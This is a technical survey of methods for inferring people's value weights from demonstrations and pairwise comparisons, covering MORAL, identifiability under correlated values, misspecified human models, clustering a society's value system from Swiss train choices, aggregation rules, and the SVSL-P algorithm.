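MORAL (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning) combines demonstrations by several experts with one person's overall comparisons. It learns a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an agent's while the agent learns to fool the network. The network's output is used to derive a reward for expert-like behaviour. The designer can add a hand-written reward for the main task.

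The algorithm then infers the weights from the person's comparisons. It first divides each learned reward by the total that the reward's own expert-imitating policy earns, so that a single answer about a reward with large numbers doesn't eliminate most of the posterior. In each round, the agent trains for a while on the rewards, combined using the current average weights. The person compares two of the agent's trajectories, and the algorithm updates the posterior. The rounds continue until no questions are left.

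Each component in MORAL represents a demonstrator rather than a named value. Peschl and colleagues prove that, when all the rewards come from demonstrations and the weights sum to one, the best policy has the smallest weighted average divergence from the experts' modelled behaviour. Each weight therefore measures how closely the agent should follow one expert, who may have had several values in mind. It can be read as a value's weight only if that expert demonstrates that value alone.

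The experiments used two grid worlds with simulated experts and answers. In the Emergency world, an agent could escort six lost people to safety or spend time at a fire extinguisher. MORAL's agent had a hand-written reward for the extinguisher and learned a rescue reward from 50 demonstrations. The simulated person always preferred the trajectory with more people saved and considered time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 25 comparisons, MORAL's agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 on fighting the fire. Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which trains a single reward network on comparisons, saved 5.62 people and scored 12.3 after 1,000 comparisons. MORAL also had the demonstrations and the hand-written reward, so better questions alone do not explain the gap.

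In the larger Delivery world, the agent could deliver packages, help people or clean tiles, with eight vases in its way. One demonstrator helped people, the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues varied the ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning that the simulated person wanted, and 25 comparisons were enough for most of the learned policies to come close to it. The authors also compared chosen questions with random ones:

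- With chosen questions, the gap between desired and actual behaviour shrank as the number of questions grew.
- With random questions, 50 comparisons gave a worse result than 25.
- When one answer in ten was random, the gap for chosen questions grew sharply, but even at three in ten it remained slightly smaller than for random questions with perfect answers.

These figures measure whether the agent's behaviour matched the request. They don't show that the method recovers a person's weights, because the simulated people did not use a weighted sum. In the Emergency world, any weight on rescues that makes one rescue worth more than all the time spent at the extinguisher gives the same answers, so the comparisons set only a minimum for that weight.

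Another test used only the two learned rewards and a simulated person who preferred to see more vases broken. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both rewards discouraged breaking them and no non-negative weights could reverse that. Peschl and colleagues see this as protection against malicious answers, provided that every demonstrator behaves safely. For the same reason, comparisons can't correct a fault that all the rewards share.

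MORAL selects its questions from pairs that the agent produces during training, and its authors acknowledge that this can leave it at a locally optimal solution. The 2026 algorithm for societies also draws on the agent's own experience, selecting pairs with QPA, a method from a 2024 paper by Hu and co-workers on the mismatch between informative questions and what an agent needs to learn. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want answers about the behaviour that the learned policies produce, because a reward fitted to arbitrary trajectories may fail on that behaviour. Such questions improve the behaviour directly, but they may not include the pairs needed to determine the weights.

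### When values rise and fall together

Some weights are hard to recover even from perfect answers and a perfect grounding. Suppose that the faster of two routes always uses less fuel, and that its lead on efficiency always equals its lead on sustainability. If both leads are d₁ and the lead on comfort is d₂, the overall lead is

(w_efficiency + w_sustainability) d₁ + w_comfort d₂.

The answers depend only on the sum of the first two weights. A traveller who cares about efficiency and not at all about sustainability gives the same answers as one with the opposite priorities. More comparisons of this kind would not help separate the two weights, because the likelihood is the same however the sum is divided between them.

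If two values' leads are strongly but imperfectly correlated, their weights can still be identified in principle, but this takes much more data. Information about how to divide weight between the two values comes from pairs in which their leads differ. If the leads have equal spread and a correlation of 0.95, the variance of their difference is one-twentieth of what it would be without correlation. Dividing the weight with the same precision would therefore take about twenty times as many similarly difficult comparisons.

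Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran into this problem in Roadworld, their route-choice environment. They simulated ten travellers with known weights and tried to recover those weights from the travellers' routes. The table shows five of the travellers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. Agreement is again the share of random pairs ranked the same way.

| True weights | Learned weights | Agreement |
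|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |

The first traveller doesn't care about sustainability, but the algorithm gave sustainability a weight of 0.148 and cut the weight of efficiency by a third. The learned weights still led to the same routes, apart from ties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors in the weights to the correlation between sustainability and efficiency. The grounding didn't cause them, as the learned scores were almost identical to the true ones.

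Their figures for the travellers' routes support this explanation. The first traveller's routes average −6.798 on sustainability, −8.991 on comfort and −4.819 on efficiency. The last traveller weights all three values equally, and that traveller's routes average −6.796, −8.993 and −4.819. An observer comparing their routes would have almost no evidence that the first traveller ignores fuel consumption.

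Correlation may not be the only cause. For the second and third travellers, the combined weight of sustainability and efficiency is nearly correct but wrongly divided between them. For the first, the combined weight also falls, from 0.67 to about 0.60, and comfort gains the difference. A road network has a limited number of routes, and the best one usually stays best when the weights change a little, so many sets of weights fit the same routes and the search can stop at any of them.

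In the Firefighters environment, the same method recovered the weights almost exactly. With a learned grounding, no weight was off by more than 0.002, and agreement was at least 99.2% for every agent. Professionalism and proximity conflict in this environment, so changing their weights visibly changes behaviour. As the weight of professionalism rises from 0 to 1, the average professionalism score rises from about 4.2 to 4.9 and the proximity score falls from about 3.5 to 2.9. The simulated firefighters also chose their actions with some randomness, so we can infer how strongly a firefighter prefers an action from how often they choose it. Roadworld's travellers always took a best route, so we can infer only which route they preferred.

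Both experiments used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer the weights from behaviour rather than from pairwise comparisons. This method assumes that the probability of a trajectory increases exponentially with its total reward. It adjusts the weights until the resulting policy visits each state and takes each action as often as the person does. The algorithm received the exact frequencies from the simulated agents' policies instead of a sample of trips. The results therefore don't show how many observations a real application would need, and a shortage of data can't explain the Roadworld errors.

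Comparisons have the same difficulty. Applying the maximum-entropy assumption to a choice between two trajectories in a predictable environment gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Both methods depend on the weights only through each trajectory's weighted total, so neither can distinguish two weightings that give every trajectory the same total.

Comparisons do have an advantage when the correlation is imperfect, because a researcher can ask about routes that nobody would choose. For the first traveller, the true and learned weights ranked about one random pair in twenty differently, so asking about those pairs would expose the error. The most useful questions about efficiency and sustainability would compare a fast route with high fuel use to a slow one with low fuel use. A system that only asks about nearly optimal routes may never find such a pair.

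### When people do not answer as the model assumes

So far, we have assumed that the person's answers follow the logistic formula. If they don't, the most likely weights under the formula may be wrong even with unlimited data and uncorrelated values.

Careless answers are the simplest case. The person in the earlier example has a first weight between 0.60 and 0.75, estimated at 0.68 with β = 10. In a third comparison, this person mistakenly picks half a unit of value 2 over one unit of value 1. The estimate drops to about 0.59, outside the correct range, because the formula gives a mistake about such a large difference an extremely low probability, and the estimate shifts toward weights that make the answer more likely. One remedy is to assume that every answer has a small fixed chance of being random, which limits the influence of any single answer. This requires enough other answers to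 show which one was the mistake.

People may also choose from fewer options than the system assumes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages. A robot that misses this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, by their true reward, of the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot shifts its estimate towards the opposite of what they want. Pairwise comparisons reduce this risk by stating both options, but a person may still look at only one of two long trajectories.

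Short-sightedness can have a similar effect. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulate a person who plans only a few steps ahead and so heads for a nearby reward without considering a distant one. A system using the standard noisy-choice model would assume that the person considered both and infer that the nearby reward can't be much worse. Across their test environments, wrongly assuming the standard model harmed inference far more than the irrational behaviour did when the system knew the type of irrationality.

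*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how the error in an inferred reward depends on the error in the model of the person. The paper studies demonstrations, but it also uses maximum likelihood. It measures the error in the human model by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first theorem applies when actions are continuous. It shows that, for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but causes the squared error in the reward parameters to exceed half its largest possible value.

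The proof constructs a person whose behaviour deviates at exactly the actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. A second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly curved, concave function of the reward parameters. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the divergence between the person and the model, where c measures the curvature. A more accurate model of the person therefore lowers this bound.

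The log-likelihood for comparisons is also concave in the weights when β is fixed. But correlated values make it almost flat in the direction that moves weight from one value to the other, so c would be close to zero and a limit of this kind would allow large errors. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data identify a unique reward. That assumption fails in Roadworld, where a small error in the answer model could change the estimate greatly.

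Their experiments were more encouraging than the first theorem. In simulations, the researchers gave demonstrators false beliefs about the environment or too little concern for the future, and small errors in the model of the demonstrator produced small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The estimated reward steadily improved as the researchers made their model more like the real players. The unknown reward in this game was a single number, the position of the landing pad, so the experiment didn't test trade-offs between values.

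Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, seek exact conditions under which a wrong model of a person's behavior is harmless. They count an inferred reward as good enough if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or, by a weaker standard, if it has the same optimal policies. They prove that a wrong model is harmless only if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for some other reward that is good enough. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so collecting more answers won't remove the errors it identifies.

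This result explains why the noise parameter β affected the inferred weights in the two-answer example. A person with β = 10 answers like a person with β = 1 whose rewards are all ten times as large. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the order of policies, so a method that can rescale its weights or estimate β will account for the difference. The method in the example could do neither, because it fixed β at 1 and forced the weights to sum to one, so it distorted the ratio between the weights instead.

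Misperception is more dangerous because it can be impossible to detect from the answers. Suppose that the traveller with weights of 2/3 for efficiency and 1/3 for sustainability consistently judges fuel use to be half of what it is. The highway's lead on sustainability then seems to be 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the traveller chooses the city route. All the traveller's answers match those of someone who perceives fuel use correctly, has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and is slightly less consistent. The model would fit the answers perfectly with those weights. A car trained on them would drive through the city centre, even though the traveller would take the highway if they knew the real fuel use.

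## From individual weights to the groups in a society

A system that can infer one person's weights can describe a population with one set of weights for everyone, a set for each person, or a set for each of a few groups. The choice affects which trade-offs the system makes on people's behalf.

Suppose that 60% of a population has weights of (0.9, 0.1) on two values and 40% has (0.1, 0.9). The average is

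0.6 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.1, 0.9) = (0.58, 0.42),

and nobody holds these weights. Members of the majority would give up as many as 9 units of value 2 for one unit of value 1, and members of the minority would give up only about 0.11. The averaged rate is about 1.4. If the choice is between one unit of value 1 and two units of value 2, 60% of people want the unit of value 1, but the averaged weights favour the other option.

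One argument for this result is that the averaged weights select the option with the higher average total. Compared with the alternative, the value 1 option raises a majority member's total by 0.7 and lowers a minority member's by 1.7, for an average change of −0.26. But a higher average is a reason to choose an option only if a point on one person's total matters as much as a point on another's, and making everyone's weights sum to one doesn't establish that.

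The average also depends on the units used to score each value. If we double all the scores on value 1, the two groups' weights become about (0.82, 0.18) and (0.05, 0.95), and everyone behaves as before. But the averaged weights become about (0.51, 0.49), which makes one original unit of value 1 worth about 2.1 units of value 2. The averaged weights now favour the value 1 option.

Estimating separate weights for each person avoids averaging across people, but it requires enough answers from everyone, and several hundred sets of weights are hard to inspect. Grouping people with similar priorities is a compromise. The members of each group contribute to one estimate, and a reader has only a few sets of weights to examine.

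### Defining and scoring a society's value system

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, represent a society's value system as a shared grounding, L sets of value weights W₁, …, W_L, and a function β that assigns each person j to one of those sets. L ranges from 1, where everyone has the same weights, to the number of people, n, where each person can have their own.

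Three measures describe how good such a model is, and all of them count the pairs of options on which rankings disagree. Two rankings disagree on a pair if they place different options higher, or if only one of them ranks the two options as tied.

*Coherence* measures how well the shared grounding matches people's alignment comparisons. If eⱼ is the share of person j's comparisons on one value that the grounding gets wrong, the coherence for that value is

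1 − (1/n) Σⱼ eⱼ.

The coherence of the whole grounding is the average over all values.

*Representativeness* measures how well each person's assigned weights match their overall comparisons. If dⱼ(W) is the share of person j's overall comparisons that weights W get wrong, it is

1 − (1/n) Σⱼ dⱼ(W_β(j)).

*Conciseness* measures how much the two most similar groups differ. For groups k and l, let dⱼ(W_k, W_l) be the share of person j's pairs that the two sets of weights rank differently. Conciseness is

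min over k ≠ l of (1/n) Σⱼ dⱼ(W_k, W_l).

All three range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They compare rankings instead of weights, so changing the units of a score doesn't affect them as long as the weights change to match.

For a small example, take three people with weights (0.9, 0.1) and two with (0.1, 0.9). All five compare the same four pairs:

| First option's lead on values 1 and 2 | Choice at (0.9, 0.1) | Choice at (0.1, 0.9) | Choice at (0.58, 0.42) |
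|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | First | Second | Second |
| (2, −1) | First | Second | First |
| (1, −12) | Second | Second | Second |
| (1, 1) | First | First | First |

Everyone answers according to their weights, except one member of the majority, who carelessly picks the second option in the last pair. The averaged weights have a representativeness of 0.70. Two groups with the true weights raise it to 0.95, and their conciseness is 0.5 because they disagree on two of the four pairs. A third group with weights (0.8, 0.2) would give the same answers as the first, so conciseness would fall to zero with no gain in representativeness. Even five separate sets of weights would leave representativeness at 0.95, because the carelessly chosen option is worse on both values and no permitted weights can produce that choice.

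Suppose four of these people accept the score for value 2 on every pair and the fifth rejects it on every pair. Coherence for value 2 is then 0.8. If everyone accepts the score for value 1, the coherence of the grounding as a whole is 0.9, which barely reflects the fifth person's complete disagreement about what value 2 means.

The 2025 study balances fit against redundancy by maximising conciseness divided by (1 − representativeness), a ratio adapted from the Dunn index, a standard clustering score. In the example, two groups score 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, and adding the redundant third group reduces the score to zero. In their 2026 work, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead minimise (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness). This ratio is about 0.033 for the two groups and 0.05 for the three, so it penalises a redundant group much less. They chose it to prioritise representativeness and to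 account for conciseness being likely to reach zero.

### Why the grounding takes priority

Learning a society's value system is a two-level problem. At the lower level, the method looks for the groundings with the highest coherence. At the upper level, it uses only those groundings and looks for the groups and weights with the best ratio. This restriction stops the model from improving its fit to people's choices by changing what the values mean.

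The grounding comes first in priority, but the method can't simply finish it before looking at overall choices. The study's supplement shows why with an example. A person judges that option a serves value 1 best, followed by c and then b, and that b serves value 2 best, followed by c and then a. Overall, this person prefers a to b and b to c. One grounding that fits the alignment comparisons is

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.3, 0.3).

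With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which is the right order. Changing c to (0.3, 0.7) fits the alignment comparisons equally well, but then no weights give that order, because preferring a to b requires a larger weight on value 1, while preferring b to c requires a larger weight on value 2.

The overall comparisons help determine the distances that ordinal alignment answers leave open, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fit the two together, with penalties that give alignment priority. However, a value's score may then partly reflect preferences people hold for other reasons.

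### Clustering Swiss train travellers

The clustering procedure is based on one from MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and co-workers for learning from people with diverse preferences. It repeats three steps:

1. Assign each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their choices.
2. Adjust the weights and the grounding network to fit the members' choices better and to push the two most similar groups apart.
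3. Raise the penalty for alignment errors on any value whose coherence is below the best level reached so far.

Such procedures often stop at a solution that small changes can't improve but larger ones might, so an outer loop stores several candidate solutions. It repeatedly picks one, sometimes adds or removes a group and perturbs the network, and then runs the three steps again.

The researchers tested the method on an existing Swiss dataset in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes, for a total of 3,492 choices. Each route had a travel time, a cost, a number of changes and a headway (the interval between trains). They assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

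The researchers derived the alignment labels from the route data rather than asking travellers which route served each value better. They counted the faster route as more time-efficient and the cheaper one as more cost-efficient. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28% of cases where neither route was better on both, they left the comfort comparison to the model.

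With three groups, the averages over ten runs were as follows:

| Weights (time, cost, comfort) | People | Representativeness | Notable trip purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.05, 0.92) | 262 | 86.5% | Business less common than average |
| (0.70, 0.04, 0.26) | 88 | 79.7% | Business: 23%, against 9% overall |
| (0.05, 0.89, 0.06) | 38 | 81.6% | Shopping: 16%, against 8% overall |

Overall representativeness was 84.5%, and coherence was 1. Conciseness is 0.429 in the results table but 46.1% in the text. The table's figure is consistent with the reported ratio of 2.77.

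The researchers chose the number of groups, since the algorithm always used as many as they allowed. The ratio was highest with two groups, but they preferred three because two had a representativeness of only 81.5%, hardly better than the 80.7% for a single group.

Part of the gain from adding groups is also automatic, because the algorithm assigns people to groups after seeing their answers. Someone who flipped a coin for all nine choices would match the predictions of any one set of weights about half the time. If the algorithm assigned that person to the best-matching of three sets with unrelated predictions, the average match would be about 64%.

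The trip purposes are better evidence that the groups are real, because the algorithm didn't use them. The time-focused group contained about 20 of the roughly 37 business travellers, compared with about 8 expected from its size. The shopping result is weaker, with about six people compared with three expected from the average share.

The researchers also ran several comparison models:

| Model | Representativeness | Coherence |
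|---|---|---|
| One group, fitted jointly | 80.7% | 1.00 |
| One group, grounding fixed before weights | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| One group, alignment penalties not raised | 89.5% | 0.83 |
| Three groups, alignment penalties not raised | 86.4% | 0.87 |
| One reward with no separate values | 96.4% | About 0.5 or lower |

Relaxing the alignment penalties improved the fit to people's choices but made the value scores less accurate. The three-group model without rising penalties fitted worse than the one-group version, even though it could have matched that fit with three identical groups, so the search probably still stopped short of the best solution.

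Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude from the 96.4% figure that travellers' preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values. Memorisation could also explain the figure. Each traveller compared different routes, so a flexible network could fit one person's choices without contradicting another's. The study describes no test on held-out choices.

The 262 people in the largest group may also care less about comfort than their weight of 0.92 suggests. When the algorithm fitted a single group, it put nearly all the weight on comfort, which the authors think may result from the freedom they gave it in the 28% of cases without labels. The comfort network also received travel time and cost as inputs, so in those cases its score could favour fast or cheap routes. In the labelled cases, the labels determined only which route was more comfortable, not by how much.

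### When people disagree about what a value means

We can't tell from the train study whether people share a grounding, because the researchers applied the same definitions to everyone. Perfect coherence means only that the network learned those definitions, and the travellers might still have rejected them.

Suppose an employee wants a fair rota, meaning one with equal workloads. The employee puts a weight of 0.7 on fairness and 0.3 on comfort, but the model scores fairness as balanced give and take between colleagues. If this score is unrelated in the data to both equal workloads and comfort, it doesn't help predict the employee's choices, and giving it any weight only adds noise. If the method also estimates how consistent the employee's answers are, the best-fitting weights are 0 for fairness and 1 for comfort, so the employee appears not to care about fairness when it is their main concern.

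If the method instead assumes that the answers are more consistent than its scores make them look, it may leave some weight on fairness. Dividing the weight between two unrelated scores makes the predicted totals less extreme, which can improve the fit. That weight would not show that the employee cares about give and take.

People can also mean opposite things by the same value. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, imagine two people who both rank security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. If a model scores security as gun control, fitting the first person's choices would require a negative weight. Value weights can't be negative, so the closest fit is zero, and the model would treat someone who strongly opposes its definition of security as someone who doesn't care about security. Abia and colleagues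 point out that a consensus between the two people would still rank security first, but its definition might match neither person's.

Cultures can differ in what even a familiar value requires. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of respect at a funeral, which calls for black clothing in Western cultures and white in Asian ones.

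Researchers can detect such disagreements by asking each person for alignment comparisons and checking each person's coherence separately. Someone whose meaning of fairness is unrelated to the shared score would disagree with it on about half of the pairs. If 5% of people were like this and everyone else agreed perfectly, average coherence would still be 0.975.

One remedy is to split the label into two values, such as equal workload and balanced give-and-take, and let people weight them separately. Another is to learn a different grounding for each group, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave for future work. Separate groundings would make the weights harder to compare, because a weight of 0.7 on fairness would refer to different things in different groups.

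### Reaching one agreement or several

Lera-Leri and colleagues combine individual value systems into one consensus, covering both what the values mean and how people prioritise them. Their method minimises the distance between the consensus and the individuals, and a parameter p determines how much large distances matter. For n people with equal influence, the consensus weight w on one value minimises

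(Σⱼ |wⱼ − w|ᵖ)^(1/p).

In the example with a 60% majority, p = 1 gives the median, so the consensus is (0.9, 0.1), which is what the majority wants. With p = 2, the consensus is the average, (0.58, 0.42). As p grows towards infinity, only the person furthest from the consensus counts, and the consensus approaches (0.5, 0.5) however large the majority is.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and p = ∞ egalitarian. This sense of "utilitarian" differs from choosing the option with the highest average total. Given a choice between one unit of value 1 and two units of value 2, the highest-average rule picks value 2, while the p = 1 consensus picks value 1.

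*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) allows participants to reach several agreements. Each participant has a score for every option on every value, a set of weights, and limits on how far they will move from their original scores and weights. The algorithm links participants whose views are within each other's limits. Linked participants gradually move towards one another but are also pulled back towards their original views, most strongly on the values they care about most. The algorithm can add or remove links along the way. In the end, each connected group shares one set of scores and weights, so different groups can attach different meanings to the same value.

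A test of this method used data from 876 participants in a consultation about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, with six policies and five values. With limits at the lower quartile of the distances between participants, the method produced 45 groups, many with only one member. It produced eight groups at the median, three at the upper quartile and one at the maximum. With eight groups, a plan to become the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands ranked first in one group and last in another, a conflict that a single ranking would hide.

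Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people's utilities improved substantially compared with the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. But utility here measures how close an agreement is to a person's original view, and splitting people into smaller groups of similar members almost guarantees an improvement. The number of groups depended on limits on how far participants were willing to move, which Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues calculated from the data. In a real negotiation, participants would have to state these limits themselves.

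### Pooled preferences in language models

Developers of language models often train one reward model on comparisons from many people without recording who gave which answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another option. If the Bradley-Terry model can give each option any score and has unlimited data on random pairs, its scores rank the options by Borda count.

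Suppose options X, Y and Z score (10, 0), (7, 10) and (5, 8) on the two values from the earlier example. The 60% majority ranks them X, Y, Z and the minority ranks them Y, Z, X. The Borda counts are 0.6 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.2 for Z, so Y wins although most people prefer X. If we remove Z, X beats Y by 0.6 to 0.4. Nobody would choose Z, since Y is better on both values, but including Z changes the winner.

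Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer Z to Y, the count for Y would fall to 0.4 and the count for Z would rise to 0.5, so X would win. A model restricted to one set of value weights is less flexible than the theorem assumes, and its ranking may not match the Borda count exactly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare this rule with maximising average utility. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. The majority slightly prefers not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority benefits greatly from it. Including the information gives higher average utility, but a chatbot trained on the pooled comparisons learns to leave it out. The two rules agree when the differences between people act like noise that is independent and identically distributed across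 options. No algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone, because they don't record how strong each preference is.

The paper proposes learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. The authors tested this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They measured how often a reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards:

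- A standard model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of cases, and one trained only on harmlessness did so in 3.7%.
- A standard model trained on both preferred it in 25.1% of cases and picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts 68.2% of the time.
- One version of the new method, judging each response by the low end of its range, reduced the first figure to 13.4%, with 66.2% on helpfulness.

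The method can detect a conflict even when nobody recorded its source, so it is useful for existing datasets, but it doesn't identify the values or groups behind the conflict. Judging responses by the low end of the range is also a choice about how to treat disagreement, because it gives the most influence to whichever person or objective rates a response worst.

Other methods try to adapt to individual users. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, some personalise language models with user embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each user's preferences. Their own method produces weights that people can read, but it needs more data from each new user. Another approach learns separate rewards for several goals and adjusts their weights when someone uses the model. MaxMin-RLHF groups people by their preferences but learns a single policy that combines the groups, whereas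 the 2026 method for sequential decisions provides a policy for each group.

These methods serve different goals. *Position* (2024), a conference paper proposing a roadmap to pluralistic alignment, distinguishes models that present a range of reasonable answers, models that can adopt a particular perspective, and models whose answers reflect how views are distributed in a population. Group weights are most directly useful for adopting a perspective, but someone still has to decide which perspective to use.

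### Whose weights govern a shared decision

A route planner can use different weights for different travellers. A railway has to run one timetable, and knowing the groups doesn't determine which timetable is best. Suppose that a group with 60% of the passengers and another with 40% give three timetables the following scores:

| Timetable | 60% group | 40% group | Average | Nash product | Lower score |
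|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

Timetable A wins a majority vote and has the highest average score. Timetable B has the highest Nash product, which multiplies the groups' scores after raising each to the power of the group's share. Timetable C wins under a max-min rule, which selects the option with the best score for the worst-off group. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) notes that adding up utilities has been the default way to aggregate values and suggests that people find the Nash product more intuitive. That appeal is relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle which rule is fair.

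The rules also require different information. Doubling one group's scores doesn't change the Nash product's ranking, but it can change the result under the average or max-min rule. Those two rules need scores that are comparable between groups, which choices within each group don't provide.

The sizes of the groups matter too, and they depend on who took part. Abia and colleagues report that 137,622 people took part in Paris's participatory budget in 2023, about 6.5% of the city's population. They also report that some studies find participants in such schemes to be wealthier than average. In that case, a city that weighted groups by their share of the answers would give wealthier residents extra influence over a budget that affects everyone.

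## Learning groups, weights and behaviour together

A designer who knows each group's value weights still has to train a policy that acts on them. One way is to fit the grounding, groups and weights to stored comparisons, then train an agent on the resulting rewards. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in their 2026 work on societies and found that the agent can behave very badly even when the fitted model predicts people's preferences well. Their algorithm SVSL-P instead learns the rewards, groups, weights and policies together, and keeps collecting people's judgements of the agent's current behaviour. It builds on SVSL (social value system learning), their clustering method from the Swiss train study, which they designed for single choices.

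### A policy that takes weights as input

SVSL-P trains one agent for all the groups with Envelope Q-learning (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019). Ordinary Q-learning estimates, for every state and action, the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state.

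In Envelope Q-learning, the estimate Q(s, a, w) is a vector with one component per value, and it depends on the weights w as well as the state and action. To act for a group with weights w, the agent picks the action with the highest w · Q(s, a, w). Training moves each estimate towards

R(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a*, w*),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The action a* and the weights w* are the combination that maximises w · Q(s′, a′, w′) over all actions a′ and all weights w′.

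Because the search covers other weights, the agent can reuse for one group what it learned while acting for another. Suppose the agent is learning for weights of (0.5, 0.5), and its best estimate for those weights in the next state is (3, 3), a weighted total of 3. Its estimate for weights of (0.8, 0.2) is (6, 1), which has a weighted total of 3.5 at (0.5, 0.5). The update uses (6, 1) because its total is higher.

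Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) note in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that Yang and co-authors proved these updates converge when the estimates are stored in a table. That proof doesn't apply to neural networks, which SVSL-P uses.

### A teacher who answers under any weights

Mu and colleagues' method, PbMORL, combines Envelope Q-learning with a learned reward vector. For each question, a teacher sees two stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and says which stretch is better under those weights. The reward network learns from the answers through the Bradley-Terry model. Because a network trained on a few early answers may be inaccurate, the algorithm collects new answers throughout training. It also recalculates the rewards of past experience whenever the network changes.

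Mu and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher is enough to find the whole convex part of the Pareto front, the part that weighted sums can reach. Asking about each value alone reveals which policies dominate which others, so in principle such questions can also find the rest of the front. In the experiments, the teacher was a program that calculated its answers from the true rewards. They report that PbMORL outperformed an agent trained directly on the true rewards on two tasks, energy storage and highway driving. That agent must have failed to reach the optimum, because no policy can earn more true reward than an optimal one.

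A question under weights of (1, 0) is an alignment comparison for the first value, but one under (0.3, 0.7) is much harder for a real person to answer. They would have to say which of two rescues they would prefer if professionalism counted for 0.3 and proximity for 0.7. SVSL-P avoids such questions by asking people only about each value and about their own overall preferences.

The easier questions provide less information about units. If a teacher answers under stated weights, doubling the learned scores for one value makes the model mispredict some answers, so the data constrain how large one value's scores are relative to another's. SVSL-P has to estimate the weights, so it lacks this check.

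### How SVSL-P works

SVSL-P trains a reward network for each value, a set of weights for each group, and a Q-function that takes weights as input. With the settings for the Firefighters environment, it works as follows:

1. Initial fit: SVSL runs on stored comparisons until representativeness, and coherence on every value, reach at least 0.85.
2. Exploration: at each time step, the agent acts on one of the learned sets of weights, chosen at random. It replaces some of its actions with random ones, at a rate that falls from 50% to 5% during training.
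3. New questions: every 500 time steps, the algorithm picks 11 of the 15 people at random and asks them about 300 pairs of trajectories from the agent's experience. Each person says which trajectory they prefer overall and which better serves each value.
4. Assignment: each person joins the group whose weights best predict a sample of their overall comparisons. If two groups' weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, everyone in them joins the larger group.
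5. Rewards and weights: three gradient steps adjust the reward networks and the groups' weights. The algorithm then repeats the assignment and these updates once.
6. Relabelling: the algorithm recalculates the reward vectors of all stored experience with the updated networks.
7. Policy: at every time step, two gradient steps of Envelope Q-learning improve the agent.

After 200,000 time steps, the algorithm returns the reward vector, the groups with their weights, and the Q-function. Entering a group's weights into the Q-function gives that group's policy.

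The initial fit uses the same outer loop as the train study, storing up to five candidates in Firefighters. The loop favours candidates with a better balance of fit and redundancy. At first, it alters one in four of those it picks, and it perturbs poorly fitting models the most. It always keeps the candidate with the highest coherence and the one with the best balance.

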